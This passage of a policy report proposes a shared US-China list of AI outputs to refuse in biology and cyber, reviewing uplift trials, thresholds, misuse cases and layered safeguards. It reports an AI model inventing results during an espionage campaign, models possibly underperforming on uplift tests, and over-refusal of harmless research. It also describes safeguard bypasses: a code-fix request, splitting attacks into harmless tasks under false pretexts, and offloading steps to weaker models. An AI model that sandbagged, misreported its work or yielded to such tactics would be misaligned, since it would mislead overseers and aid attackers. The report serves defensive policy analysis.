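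Finally, the researcher wants to test the vaccine against future strains and asks how to change the virus so that it spreads more easily or escapes existing immunity. The researcher may be sincere, but the answer would be a design for a more dangerous virus, so the model refuses even a verified user. It can still discuss how health agencies track new strains and how vaccine makers update their products. The few scientists approved to do such experiments can consult specialist colleagues, so the refusal hinders them relatively little.

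### How much models help

Studies of chemical and biological uplift reach different conclusions, mostly because they measure different tasks. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It was unclear whether a novice could use such answers to carry out laboratory work.

Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, tested this in the summer of 2025 by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, participants taught themselves skills that together model building a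 virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial cannot show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. They calculated afterwards that, at the rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

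The partial results suggest some benefit. When growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In a statistical model that combined the tasks, AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions.

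#### Help on a computer

AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

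The commentary *Novice Uplift?* reports that the novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so they got most answers wrong either way. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Uplift may therefore grow as people get better at using AI, even if the models don't change. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

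#### Help with planning

Two companies have tested whether AI helps people write attack plans, and got different results. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Plans from the group using Claude with its safeguards removed scored 2.53 times as high as plans from the group using the internet.

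In a much larger Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with limited scientific training, including 137 for chemical scenarios and 139 for biological ones. Some wrote a plan with the model from the start, some used only the internet, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

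Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale in both new and revised plans. The radiological plans met this standard, but the chemical and biological plans did not. In the chemical scenarios, the model improved the logistics of revised plans but not their science. Under this standard, even a large effect would not count if it appeared in only one of the two comparisons, which may partly explain why Amazon's result differed from Anthropic's. Anthropic's groups were also small enough for a few good planners to affect the result.

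#### What developers conclude

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the underlying model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

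The evidence behind this judgment is mixed. The model scored 58% on a virology test on which experts average 22%. Biology experts who worked with it gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero. It also made errors of a factor of ten or more, which less expert users tended to carry forward.

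Anthropic had been less sure in June, when it called the CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the September finding, pointed out that the finding depended on evaluations by people.

A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as "High" without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, and it kept the classification for GPT-5.5. Marshall and colleagues report that Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to have reached an early-warning level but not the critical level.

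### Where to set the threshold

Whether a model crosses the threshold depends largely on which test is used. By early 2025, the best models had outscored the average expert on virology questions, but in laboratory tests, models from the same year gave novices modest help at most.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute associated a future laboratory finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which gives a rough sense of what such a result would mean. Active Site's range makes a fivefold effect very unlikely for models from mid-2025. But those models are now more than a year old, and because laboratory trials are slow, the models tested will usually be that old by the time governments read the results.

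Trials with novices may also miss the people who would benefit most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model may recognize an uplift trial and perform below its ability.

Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with this uncertainty by adding safeguards once they can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory took a similar approach when it could not rule out that most models had passed its yellow line for biological and chemical risk. The two governments could adopt the same rule. Few developers can afford a trial with hundreds of people, so a cheap test of virology and chemistry knowledge could exempt clearly weak models.

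The prohibited tier could reasonably apply to every new model regardless of ability, because almost nobody has a legitimate need for what it covers. The threshold would then only decide when a developer must start verifying users for sensitive work. Better evidence on uplift would be most useful for setting this threshold, because a strict one would burden legitimate users.

The governments would also have to agree on what to compare a model with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether a new model, Beam, helped novices plan a biological attack more than China's Kimi K3 did. The report concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but the trial had few participants and a large outlier, so it cannot establish this.

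Comparing a new model with Kimi K3 makes sense for measuring how much danger a release adds, since an attacker can already download Kimi K3. But if every developer does this, each model can help an attacker slightly more than the last without any release appearing to add much danger. A joint threshold should therefore compare models with ordinary internet search, as the Active Site and Amazon trials did.

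### A list that does not instruct attackers

A detailed public list would show attackers what is worth asking, so the two governments could publish the categories and keep the details confidential, as with the test questions. BioTIER did this for a dangerous topic on which most of the 52 models answered every question, calling it only "CA-1" and withholding its name.

Secrecy makes agreement harder, since a developer can't train a filter on a category it knows only by name, and neither government can be sure the other interprets the category the same way. DNA screening offers a partial solution. Researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, helped develop SecureDNA, which uses cryptography to compare an order with a database of hazards without revealing either to the other party. This works because computers can match DNA sequences. A similar system for chatbots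 would be much less reliable, because two people can ask the same dangerous question in entirely different words.

Each government could give its own developers detailed examples and share only the categories with the other government. The two lists would differ on borderline cases, but a shared minimum only requires them to overlap on the most dangerous outputs.

### Biological design tools

A list of refusals works for models that hold conversations, but it is harder to apply to biological design tools. These are specialized AI models that learn from protein or genetic sequences and then predict how a molecule will behave or propose new molecules. Scientists use them to develop drugs and vaccines. A user typically enters a sequence or a desired property, so there may be no stated purpose on which to base a refusal. Many of the tools are also free to download.

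Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for the model, which was released in 2025 and works with genetic sequences. This makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out, because someone with the right data and skills could train a downloaded copy on the missing material. Screening DNA orders provides a later check, since a design can't cause harm until someone produces it.

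The two kinds of model are also becoming harder to separate. General-purpose models can now operate design tools for a user, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that such a combination can give help that the general-purpose model alone would have restricted. General-purpose models can also do some of the design themselves. In one test of designing genetic sequences, Anthropic's Mythos scored above the 75th percentile of human participants, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The prohibited tier should therefore cover what a frontier model does with other software as well as what it writes. Design tools that people run themselves would need a separate agreement.

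### The cost to legitimate research

Strict safeguards have already hindered researchers considerably. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter, which cut these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The filter still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

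Some refusals of harmless questions are avoidable. In the BioTIER test, the model that refused the most dangerous questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only 76% of the harmless ones. But within weeks, Google raised the share of dangerous questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused from about 46% to 74%, and the model still answered almost as many harmless ones. Most wrongly refused questions were close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so defining that boundary more clearly would help legitimate users too.

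Verification would do less for scientists whom foreign companies will not serve. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so a vaccine researcher there could not become a verified user, however good their credentials. If the sensitive tier is closed to such researchers, they will use whatever model will answer their questions, as the operators of the life science platform in Anthropic's reseller case did. Each country would need to verify its own scientists for access to its own models.

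### Suspicion of state weapons programs

Each government suspects the other of breaking rules both have accepted. The US State Department has repeatedly questioned China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001, and Chinese officials have accused it of blocking inspections and of doing military biological work abroad. According to Anthropic, US intelligence agencies wrote in their 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programs.

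The two countries do not need to resolve these suspicions to agree on a list aimed at non-state actors. Both supported Resolution 1540 despite them, because each had its own reasons to keep the weapons from terrorists. Both should be able to accept the prohibited tier on the same grounds.

The sensitive tier is more delicate because a government that verifies its own scientists might include those at military laboratories, and its rival could not easily tell vaccine work from weapons work. Companies also have trouble telling the two apart. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic caught state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biology. Such research can also serve medicine or defense, although the headline describes the groups' work as weapons development.

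The two governments could agree only on the prohibited tier and leave the sensitive tier to national rules, so neither would have to approve the other's scientists. A list of refusals for public models would not stop a state weapons program from building or modifying a model for its own use.

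## A common list of cyber outputs

Cyberattacks are the most urgent subject for a joint list because criminals and spies already use AI models to carry them out. They are also harder to address than chemical and biological weapons because no treaty bans cyber weapons, both governments run offensive cyber operations that they will not give up, and an attacker and a defender may ask a model for the same thing.

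A model with the right software can also do much of the work of a cyberattack itself. Someone who gets a model's advice on a biological weapon still has to do the laboratory work, which most of the novices in Active Site's trial could not complete.

### From Mythos to open-weight models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The company judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how selected organizations instead used Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers could get a similar model.

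Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among the first partners. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

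*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the April announcement as the turning point that restarted talks between the two governments. It also reports that the project included no Chinese institutions and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese users benefit when Microsoft or Apple repairs a product that both countries use. But Mythos did not help secure software that only Chinese companies maintain, and China had to trust that nobody would use the model to attack it.

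On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Fable 5 passed risky cyber requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to trusted partners.

The US government's export control order followed three days later. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

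The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing the incident down, although it also trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The filter flags harmless coding requests more often.

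On June 30, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to a group of US organizations the government had approved, which is why MacCarthy and Schonander describe the government as still restricting it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

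This is a discouraging precedent for a joint list. An American company and the US government had tested Fable 5's safeguards together before launch, and they still disagreed about whether finding flaws in a piece of code was dangerous help or routine defense. American and Chinese negotiators would have to settle the same question with far less trust in each other.

#### The Chinese releases

Four days after the export order, Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2. CAISI judged its cyber ability to be level with that of an Anthropic model from February. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak.

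Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August it announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners helped with the evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open-weight models this capable would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The article also suggests that people might be more alarmed than the threat justifies, citing the July tests of Kimi K3.

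Events since then favor Brockman's view. Anthropic had predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Less than five months later, Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests.

### Misuse so far

The best-known case came a year before the Shenzhen summit. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

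The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defenses. They split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check everything it claimed to have stolen.

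Anthropic did not disclose how it identified the group (*Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack*, The Star, 2025). Asked about the case, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian rejected "groundless accusations" and said that China opposes hacking and fights it under its laws (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

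China makes similar accusations against the United States. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the center that sets China's standard time, which banks, power companies and transport depend on. Fortune (2025) reported that the ministry said it had evidence but did not publish it with the accusation, and that the US embassy responded with accusations of its own.

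In March 2026, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that the United States had been attacking China's critical infrastructure and "pre-positioning" in it since before AI was developed (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access in peacetime for use in a conflict.

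More recent cases show how far these methods have spread. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a Russian-speaking spy whose AI agents tested the operation's malware against security products and rebuilt it whenever a product detected it. AI agents did nearly all of the work when criminals whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private, collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours.

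The criminals and spies in these cases used Anthropic's ordinary models, not Mythos or Fable, so a capability threshold set at Mythos's level would have missed them all. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. A joint threshold should also be based on what models can do, since a model two generations behind the best can still run an extortion campaign.

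### Sorting the outputs

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has suggested that the two governments define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for the next round of talks, and would start with exchanges between technical experts. Their caution makes sense for cyber operations as a whole, because such red lines would restrict both countries' armed forces and intelligence services. A list of outputs that public models must refuse could be much narrower.

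Anthropic already sorts cyber work into categories that negotiators could borrow. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone can use the company's generally available models to review their own code for flaws, fix known problems and sort security alerts. Since October 2026, verified professionals have been able to apply for three levels of further access. The lowest covers defensive work such as analyzing malicious software, the next covers authorized break-in tests, and the highest covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for the highest level.

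Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. An earlier version of the rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, prohibits activities that are almost always malicious and have little or no defensive use. It allows "dual use" activities for people who can show that they need them, because these activities have real defensive uses.

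A joint list on the same principle might look like this:

| Category | Refuse to everyone | Allow to verified defenders | Leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion software | Writing or improving it, or running an extortion campaign | Analyzing captured samples | Advice on backups and recovery |
| Attacks on hospitals, power and finance | Disrupting live services or causing physical damage | Authorized tests of these systems | Repairing known flaws |
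| Self-spreading code | Creating it or making it spread further | Analyzing captured samples in isolation | History of past outbreaks, help with detection |
| Large-scale automated intrusion | Breaking into many systems without their owners' permission | Authorized tests with a fixed list of targets | Checking one's own systems and logs |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | No general ban | Proving that a flaw is exploitable | Finding and repairing flaws in one's own code |

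The two countries have the strongest common interest in banning AI models from helping with self-spreading code, because nobody can reliably control where it goes. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, which the United States blamed on North Korea, disrupted hospitals in Britain and universities and gas stations in China. It used an attack method that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of. Even a government with its own cyber weapons can therefore have reason to keep such code away from everyone else.

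Extortion also harms both countries. In November 2023, criminals attacked the American arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted trading in US government bonds. Manufacturing is also exposed. MacCarthy and Schonander cite S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who argue that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's factory output would affect the world the way the COVID pandemic did.

Large-scale intrusion is harder to define. The 2025 espionage campaign might have fallen outside the narrow cyber clause in California's SB 53 because people approved its main steps. A definition based on the number of targets would work better, provided the developer counts them across all of a user's activity, since each of the campaign's tasks looked harmless on its own. The definition also needs to avoid the word "espionage", because neither government would sign a ban on spying. Both could agree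 that public models should not break into dozens of organizations for anyone.

The last row, on finding and exploiting flaws, would cause the most argument. The row depends on who owns the code the user is examining, but ownership means little for open-source software, which anyone may copy and run. Finding a flaw in Linux lets a volunteer repair it for everyone, but it also lets an attacker use the flaw against anyone who has not yet installed the repair. The two governments could leave this row to national rules, as they could with sensitive biology.

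### One request, two users

Suppose a user gives a model the internet address of a hospital's patient records system. The user asks the model to check the system for a certain published flaw and, if the flaw is there, to prove it by getting in.

If the user runs security for the hospital, this is good practice. Many organizations delay repairs because they doubt that a flaw matters on their own system, and a successful test shows that it does. Anyone who makes the same request without the hospital's permission is asking for help with a crime. Both users could type the same words, and the model would take the same actions.

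The proposed list puts this request in the middle tier. For an unverified user, the model would explain the flaw, how to look up which version of the software the hospital runs, and how to install the patch, but it would not touch the live system. A hospital employee can follow these steps without breaking in.

A verified tester could go further, but verifying who the tester is doesn't establish that this hospital agreed to the test. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it largely has to take their word for it. A developer could add a technical check, such as asking the user to place a code somewhere on the system that only an administrator can change. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already do something similar. The check would stop an outsider, but not a dishonest employee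 or an intruder who already controls the system.

Even a verified tester would get no help with shutting down the records system or copying every patient's file, because a test requires neither. The refuse-to-everyone column is easier to apply than the middle one because the developer doesn't need to know who the user is.

Verification also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for defensive access within two days and applications for break-in testing within two weeks, but high demand has slowed the latter. A hospital under attack cannot wait that long, so defenders would need approval before an emergency.

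### What happened to earlier cyber agreements

The closest precedent between the two governments is a pledge that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015. Each side promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking in order to help its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, such as the theft of about 22 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which American officials had blamed on Chinese hackers that summer.

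The pledge had some success. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye also credited reforms in China's military and American pressure, including criminal charges and a threat of sanctions. In late 2018, a senior National Security Agency official said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the pledge allowed, and the United States charged two more alleged hackers that December. China denied breaking the pledge.

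The pledge was narrow, and each side could look for violations on its own networks. A list of model outputs could have the same advantages. But whether a theft broke the pledge depended on the hacker's motive, and an outsider who sees that someone stole the plans for an aircraft engine can't easily tell whether the thief meant to help a company or the air force. A rule about what a model does for a test account avoids this problem.

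In the same year, experts from 20 governments, including the United States and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms at the United Nations, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. One norm is that states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure in breach of international law. Another is that they should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for such wrongful acts. Both countries reaffirmed the norms in 2021.

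Both governments still officially support the norms, and each accuses the other of ignoring them. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in US communications, energy, transport and water systems, in some cases for at least five years. China denied this and now accuses the United States of the same conduct. The norm does not clearly prohibit hidden access, which does no damage until someone uses it, so each government can prepare to attack the other's power grid and say that it has kept its promise.

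The UN Convention against Cybercrime is the only one of the three texts that deals mainly with private criminals. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus in December 2024. China signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and the United States did not. Human rights groups and technology companies had warned that governments could use the evidence-gathering powers it grants against dissidents. The United States belongs to the older Budapest Convention, which China has never joined.

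The two countries therefore favor different treaties, but both treaties require members to outlaw making or supplying programs intended for cybercrime, and both exempt authorized security testing. American and Chinese lawyers could start their discussions from these shared provisions and use the exemption as the basis for the middle tier.

### When states use criminal groups

A list aimed at non-state actors assumes that governments and criminals are separate, but in hacking they often overlap. In March 2025 the United States charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two police officials and employees of a contractor called i-Soon. Prosecutors alleged that i-Soon sometimes hacked on government orders and sometimes acted on its own initiative, then offered the stolen data to Chinese agencies. China called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China rejects U.S. groundless accusations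 on cyberattack* (2025).

One group in Anthropic's September report is even harder to classify. Its Chinese-speaking members included two undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group used Claude around the clock to search security products for unknown flaws, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group also collected material that matched state intelligence priorities. Anthropic does not say that the members worked for the government, and they may have just been building a portfolio to show employers.

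AI makes these distinctions harder to draw. Investigators used to treat sophisticated methods as a sign that a state was behind an attack, but CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that small groups and individuals can now run operations that once needed many skilled people. A rule that applied only after someone proved the attacker was a private criminal would rarely apply.

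The rule could still hold if it applied to developers instead of attackers. A developer would refuse the outputs in the first column to every user, whether a gang member, a contractor or an intelligence officer. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used a commercial American model under false pretenses, and under this rule the model should have refused it just as it would a criminal. Each government would benefit when models refused to help the other's hackers. China would also gain some protection at home, since, according to Anthropic, the students' hands-on break-ins were all against Chinese victims.

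The middle tier has the same weakness as the sensitive tier in biology, since a government could certify its own contractors as defenders. To limit this, Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organization to share its access, and takes extra care with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Chinese applicants would have trouble passing such a review. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and American officials suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies see the reports. American agencies sometimes keep flaws secret to use in their own operations. Neither government is likely to accept the other's list of trusted defenders.

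A government could also give a criminal group an unrestricted model. The 2015 norm against letting others use a state's territory has not stopped governments from tolerating criminals they find useful. CNAS argues that the most serious risks from Chinese AI come from the Chinese state itself. If so, a list for non-state actors would be a partial measure, but it would still deny help to the many extortion gangs that no government protects.

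## Safeguards that would enforce the lists

The developer of a hosted model can enforce a list of forbidden outputs at five points: when a user opens an account, when a request arrives, while the model responds, as the answer goes out, and when the developer reviews the account's past activity.

No single layer of safeguards has to be perfect. OpenAI worries less about one dangerous answer getting through than about sustained help, because someone making a biological weapon would probably need troubleshooting at many steps (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that combining defenses from different stages stopped more attacks but slightly reduced usefulness and speed.

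### The layers, in the order a request meets them

#### Identity checks and access tiers

A company decides which version of its service a user gets based on some evidence of who they are. An email address or phone number is often enough for ordinary access, but sensitive work requires more. OpenAI asks applicants to Daybreak, its cyber access program, which defensive tasks they want to do, and does not approve everyone. Individuals must also pass a government ID check. Since September 2026 they have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device or return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

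A higher tier often means looser safeguards on the same model, as with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Identity checks take staff time, reduce users' privacy, and can shut out capable people who have no institution to vouch for them. They fail when someone steals a verified account, presents false papers or misuses real credentials. But asking the model to judge a user's credentials during a conversation is worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Opus 5.

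#### The filter on the request

A filter reads each request, often with the earlier conversation, and scores how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score is above a cutoff, the company can block the request, send it to a weaker model or examine it more closely. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual filter that any developer can download. The filter labels each request safe or unsafe and names the policy category that fits best.

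A company could have a second large model read everything, but this might double the cost of the service. A probe is much cheaper. It is a small classifier that uses the numbers the main model computes while processing a request, so it needs very little extra computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a probe decided the clear cases and a large model handled the rest, which were fewer than 10% of requests. The combination was more accurate than the large model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

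These Google DeepMind researchers also found that probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones. A new design largely fixed this but did little against attackers who kept adapting. Cyber requests were particularly difficult because harmful ones closely resemble defensive work and, to some extent, ordinary programming.

Fable 5.1 has a similar two-stage filter. On most interfaces, flagged cyber requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged gets a weaker answer instead of none. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the filter flagged requests so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

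The developer chooses the filter's cutoff. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wide "safety margin", so the filter also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that more than 95% of early sessions involved no switch to a weaker model. Up to 5% did, which is almost certainly far more than the share of users planning an attack.

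#### Trained refusal

If the request passes the filter, the model receives it along with any standing instructions from the developer. The model can answer fully, answer in part or refuse. Refusing takes almost no extra computing once the developer has trained the model to do it.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its filters in seven languages and 16 policy areas, most of them unrelated to weapons or hacking. With no standing instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions from Anthropic's chat app, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. The instructions removed about nine-tenths of the harmful responses, but business customers building their own products on the model might not use them.

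Users can sometimes talk a model out of refusing. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a long conversation. To compensate, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it stricter with users flagged as high risk based on their records.

#### The filter on the answer

Another filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway. Anthropic's first version of these filters checked requests and answers separately and missed some attacks in which neither looked harmful alone, so the company built one that checks both together.

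Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the two designs by paying people to attack them with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old design in 695,000 attempts, and two in the new one in 226,000, which is about half the rate. But the new design needed about 50% more computing than the old one. Anthropic then added a cheap first stage and probes, with these results:

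| Anthropic's filters | Extra computing | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation (2025) | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| Next generation (2026) | about 1% | 0.05% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness in the final version of its filters and no universal jailbreak. Getting past a filter can also make a model's answers worse. When testers disguised science questions in ways that had fooled the old filters, a model's accuracy fell from 74% to as low as 32%.

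An answer filter fails to stop misuse when every answer is acceptable on its own. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on known software flaws and never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers got permitted pieces of work from Fable 5.1 and used a weaker model for the harmful steps. Anthropic thinks less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1.

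#### Monitoring accounts over time

Monitoring uses records of many requests, including past alarms, and leads to warnings, stricter settings or closed accounts. It is the only layer that can detect a harmful project made of harmless-looking steps.

It also limits retries. Suppose a project needs ten dangerous answers, and each request has an independent 50% chance of getting past the other layers. The chance that all ten succeed the first time is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But a user who can retry freely needs about 20 requests on average to get all ten. If the company closes the account at the fifth blocked request, the user's chance of getting all ten answers before that is about 9%.

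The user could open another account. OpenAI's threat model includes people who spread a harmful project over several accounts, products and tools, which is one reason to link monitoring to identity checks. Some monitoring happens only after the model has answered, when the answer may already have caused harm. Monitoring also requires staff and reduces users' privacy, since companies have to keep records of what people ask. To use Fable 5, customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

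### Why almost all alarms are false

Even very accurate filters produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of a service's 10 million daily requests are harmful, and that its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day the filter would flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
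|---|---|---|
| Requests in a day | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Missed or correctly passed | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

About 0.9% of the alarms are real, or 95 ÷ (95 + 10,000). Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise that share only to 1%. To make half the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 100,000. Even at the 0.05% rate that Anthropic reports, the company would get about 5,000 false alarms a day.

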